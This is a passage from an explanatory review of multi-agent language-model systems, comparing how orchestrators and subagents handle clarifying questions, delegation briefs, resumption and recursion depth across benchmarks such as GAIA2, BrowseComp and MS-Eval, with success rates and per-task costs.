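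When subagents could ask, 92 per cent of cases recovered, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. More frequent polling brought more recoveries and shorter delays but took more of the orchestrator's time. Part of the difference comes from the wait for the next review. If a tool disappears at a random moment, that wait averages about half the polling interval, which is 2.5 steps when polling every five, five when polling every ten, and ten when polling every 20. A subagent that notices the loss can ask on its next turn, and one that has no problem doesn't use any of the orchestrator's time.

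Across complete GAIA2 scenarios, frequent polling helped on the adaptability tasks but could lower overall success because it interrupted subagents that were making progress. Waiting for an error before reviewing the work could miss a new email that changes what the user wants, since every tool may keep working.

A missing tool is probably one of the easier problems for a subagent to recognise, because calls to it fail. The heat-pump child gets no error when it looks up the wrong cost. The 92 per cent figure therefore applies to problems that cause errors, and the rate for ambiguous questions could be much lower.

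Feng and colleagues also disabled one kind of revision at a time on GAIA2. Success fell by 10.2 points without changes to the task, 7.8 without new background information, 7.1 without changes to the tools, and 6.3 without budget changes. These losses add up to about 31 points, more than POrchestra's 12.5-point lead over AOrchestra, so they must overlap. For example, a subagent that can't get a new tool may also have no use for the extra steps it would have requested. The largest loss came from disabling the kind of revision the heat-pump child needs, a clearer or different task.

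Removing any part of the message also lowered success, and removing the evidence lowered it the most. A parent doesn't have access to the material its child used, so a bare request to include radiators gives it little basis for a decision. Including the installer's quotation would let the parent check whether the request makes sense.

### Who decides to ask?

On GAIA2, POrchestra's subagents are instructed to report every new message from the user or the applications before they do anything else with outside effects, so they didn't always have to recognise for themselves that they should ask. This rule may account for part of the gain on adaptability.

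Feng and colleagues give an example of a changing task. A user wanted to meet a client, Deniz, at a wine bar. If Deniz confirmed within three minutes of being emailed, the agent was to book a cab and message some colleagues. Otherwise, it was to stop. The subagent made the reservation, sent the email and then reported three incoming messages. The first two came from other people. When Deniz's reply arrived, the subagent judged that the three minutes had already passed and asked the orchestrator whether to read the email or stop. The orchestrator told it to check. Deniz had confirmed, so the subagent booked the cab and messaged the colleagues.

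In a paired run with AOrchestra, the first subagent waited three minutes, concluded that no confirmation had come, and finished. A second subagent checked and agreed, and the task failed. POrchestra's rule made the subagent report each email, but the orchestrator's reply kept the subagent from stopping too soon.

The distinction between following a rule and noticing a problem matters because models may not ask questions unless told to. Gulati and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash asked none in 100 office-task sessions. The same model scored 53.9 per cent on GAIA2 as both orchestrator and subagent in POrchestra, which gives it explicit commands for asking and instructions about when to use them. Good instructions may have led the model to ask when it needed to, or most of the benefit may have come from the required reports. Feng and colleagues don't report how many requests their subagents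 made, or how many of those were not required by a rule, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

They suggest that strong models can often recognise when to change course, and leave training a general ability to ask as future work.

### The parent has to know how to reply

A return channel didn't help every orchestrator. When the orchestrator was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, without special training, POrchestra and AOrchestra both completed 29.7 per cent of the GAIA2 scenarios. POrchestra scored higher on adaptability (12.9 per cent against 3.1) but lower on search (65.6 per cent against 75). The small model may have had trouble turning requests into useful changes, or the interruptions may have disrupted its planning.

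POrchestra took the lead after the model had learned from a stronger orchestrator's decisions, scoring 43.8 per cent to AOrchestra's 39.1. POrchestra's own training method, which also uses subagents' requests to improve earlier decisions, raised its score to 49.2 per cent. When Feng and colleagues stopped using the requests this way but kept the reward for finishing tasks, it scored 46.1 per cent. The subagents' questions were useful for training as well as for the current task, though part of their value depended on the parent having learned how to use them.

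A bad reply can also mislead a child. One subagent, looking for an article that compared AI writing assistants, asked for help finding the official website. The orchestrator guessed that the address was academic-writing.org. The subagent searched that site, found nothing, and eventually discovered that it belonged to a human essay-writing service. The task ran out of time.

In another failed run, the subagent needed the date of an article that had disappeared from the web, and it had only a search engine and a page reader. After several searches, it asked for direct access to an archive of old web pages. The request was sensible but came too late, and the task timed out. Feng and colleagues use the run to teach the orchestrator to provide that access from the start.

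Both failures come from training tasks that Feng and colleagues selected to illustrate their method, so they don't show how often questions are bad or late. Feng and colleagues also don't report the number of clarification loops. POrchestra has no separate cap on requests and relies on the shared budgets described earlier to end such loops. On software tasks, it also instructs subagents to handle ordinary errors and failed tests themselves before asking for a revision.

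### What the questions cost

Feng and colleagues separate the cost of communication from the rest for runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent. At their exchange rate, the average costs per task were as follows:

| Benchmark and system | Routine orchestration | Questions and replies | Subagents' work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, AOrchestra | 3.3 cents | None | 5.5 cents | 8.8 cents |
| GAIA, POrchestra | 2.1 cents | 2.7 cents | 3.0 cents | 7.8 cents |
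| GAIA2, AOrchestra | 2.9 cents | None | 14.0 cents | 16.9 cents |
| GAIA2, POrchestra | 1.4 cents | 0.9 cents | 7.8 cents | 10.1 cents |

Questions and replies made up 9 per cent of POrchestra's cost on GAIA2 and an estimated 35 per cent on GAIA. On both, the subagents' own work cost a little over half as much as AOrchestra's, and this saving was larger than the cost of the questions and replies.

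This fits the break-even rule. If an error would waste a subagent's default 30 steps, a question that takes two steps breaks even when the risk of error is about 7 per cent. The figures cover only money, and Feng and colleagues don't report how long users waited for an answer.

### Systems whose subagents only report back

Other recent systems perform well without letting subagents send questions back. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to delegate web research to copies of itself. Each subagent receives only a brief from the main agent and returns only a final report. Subagents can't delegate further, so the tree has one level below the root.

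The brief has to supply what the subagent would otherwise need to ask. Lan and colleagues observed that subagents given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the main agent had already confirmed. They therefore require the main agent to write as if to a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what the investigation has established, what remains uncertain and which approaches have already failed. Knowing why the subtask matters would probably be enough for the heat-pump child to tell which cost to find, but not whether to include the radiators.

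Each important conclusion in the subagent's report must cite its source, because the main agent can't see how the subagent reached it. Citations help the main agent catch invented facts, but they don't necessarily reveal misunderstandings. For example, a subagent could correctly cite an installer's website for a purchase price of £12,000 when the main agent needed a different figure.

The resulting model scored 68.1 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, compared with 43.4 for the model it started from. The gain came from training, delegation and better briefs together, so it doesn't show how many misunderstandings the briefs prevented. On GAIA, the model scored 82.5 per cent, higher than any of POrchestra's results. The two projects used different models and tools, so this comparison doesn't measure the return channel's value, but the score shows that a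 system can do well on such questions without one.

*Hermes* prompts its subagents, which also see only their task, to state any missing essential information instead of guessing. A subagent can therefore return its question as its answer.

Whether a subagent's report of missing information helps depends on when it arrives. In the standard configuration, the main agent has three turns. It can launch up to three subagents on each of the first two, and it must answer on the third. If a subagent launched on the first turn reports missing information, the main agent can write a better task on the second, but if the report comes after the second turn, the main agent can only guess, because it can't launch any more subagents.

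*Hermes* also provides evidence that delegating is a separate skill from solving problems. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved 37.1 per cent of competition mathematics problems by itself but only 16.2 per cent when it had to delegate. After training, it reached 47.3 per cent with delegation, while its score without delegation hardly changed. Like the small orchestrator in POrchestra, it gained little from a more flexible structure until it learned to use one.

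### Resuming a subagent

Resuming a subagent after it has finished is a middle option between a final report and a true return channel. The main agent in *MS-Eval* has instructions to prefer this option when the subagent already has the relevant context. A heat-pump child that had returned its question as its answer could then continue with its notes intact.

The exchange continues only if the parent recognises that the report contains a question and resumes that subagent, rather than starting a new one or working with the incomplete answer. *MS-Eval* tells the main agent to run subagents in the foreground by default, so a parent that has launched several together would presumably read the first one's question only after the whole group had finished. In POrchestra, by contrast, control passes to the orchestrator as soon as a subagent asks a question.

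According to *MS-Eval*, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all let a main agent delegate to subagents, which work in separate contexts and return short summaries. The benchmark runs on Kimi-Code, an open-source tool with built-in subagents. These subagents have instructions to complete their assignment and then report the result, and they can't create subagents of their own.

*MS-Eval* compared this arrangement with a single agent on 166 office and research tasks, using eight models. Delegation raised the cost per task by $0.10 to $4.20 for every model except Kimi K3, for which it saved $0.40 and raised the success rate by 10.2 points. It lowered the success rates of the two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. These comparisons cover the whole arrangement, so they don't isolate the effect of resuming.

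One variant tested close to ideal instructions. Annotators wrote a plan for each task that specified when to delegate, which subagents to use and what each should do, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash received this plan with the task. Where it delegated, its success rate was almost the same as a single agent's. On the tasks it solved, the longest sequence of steps was about 13 per cent shorter, but the cost was 3.2 times as high. These ratios are derived from the benchmark's normalised scores. A good division of work therefore saved time but did not make the answers more reliable, at least for this model.

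One reason may be that subagents' errors spread into the final result. Across the eight models, this caused more than half of the delegating agents' failures on tasks that a single agent solved. A return channel could prevent some of these errors, but only where the subagent had doubts. If the subagent was confidently wrong, the parent would need to check the result itself.

*MS-Eval* also prevents endless runs by stopping a run after six repetitive tool calls in a row and limiting each agent to 100 steps and two hours. The repetition rule might miss reworded searches like those in the Greenland example.

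### One layer of subagents

POrchestra's orchestrator directs a single layer of subagents, and only one of them is active at a time. Every question therefore goes directly to the agent that holds the whole plan. In the idealised tree, only the root's three children can ask such an agent directly. The other 117 workspaces below the root have parents that hold only part of the plan and may have to pass the question on.

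POrchestra does not test whether a question can get all the way from a leaf to the root, which takes four exchanges between neighbouring levels. If each exchange succeeded 92 per cent of the time, as in the test with missing tools, and the exchanges were independent, the question would succeed about 72 per cent of the time. The true rate could be higher if workers in the middle repair unclear questions before passing them up, or lower if they replace precise replies with vague ones on the way down.

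Because POrchestra runs only one subagent at a time, it also avoids the idealised tree's potential problems of questions queuing at the parent and two siblings each waiting for the other to choose a period. Feng and colleagues chose this design partly because, on their tasks, systems that ran one subagent at a time did better than the one that ran several at once. They leave coordinating simultaneous requests to future work.

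*Hermes* includes one test with two levels below the root, although its subagents can't ask questions before they report. When subagents were allowed to delegate, the fully trained model's score rose from 47.3 to 55.6 per cent, while the score of a model that had completed only the first stage of training rose from 39.9 to 40.8 per cent. Both had trained with only one level below the root, so the fully trained model could apply what it had learned to a deeper tree.

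The extra level also allowed much more computation. With one level, the main agent can launch six subagents over two turns, so a run uses at most seven contexts. If each of those six can launch six more, the maximum is 43. When the main agent could continue through three successive contexts, still with one level of subagents, a run could use up to 21 contexts, and the score was 53.0 per cent. Much of the improvement from the second level may therefore come from more computation rather than from depth.

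In the reproduction study *Think, But Don't Overthink*, by contrast, deeper recursion made the model slower and less accurate on a simple search task. Neither study shows how workers at different levels would handle ambiguity. The mathematics problems in *Hermes* include everything needed to solve them, so a parent that is unsure what its child needs to know can copy the whole problem into the child's task.
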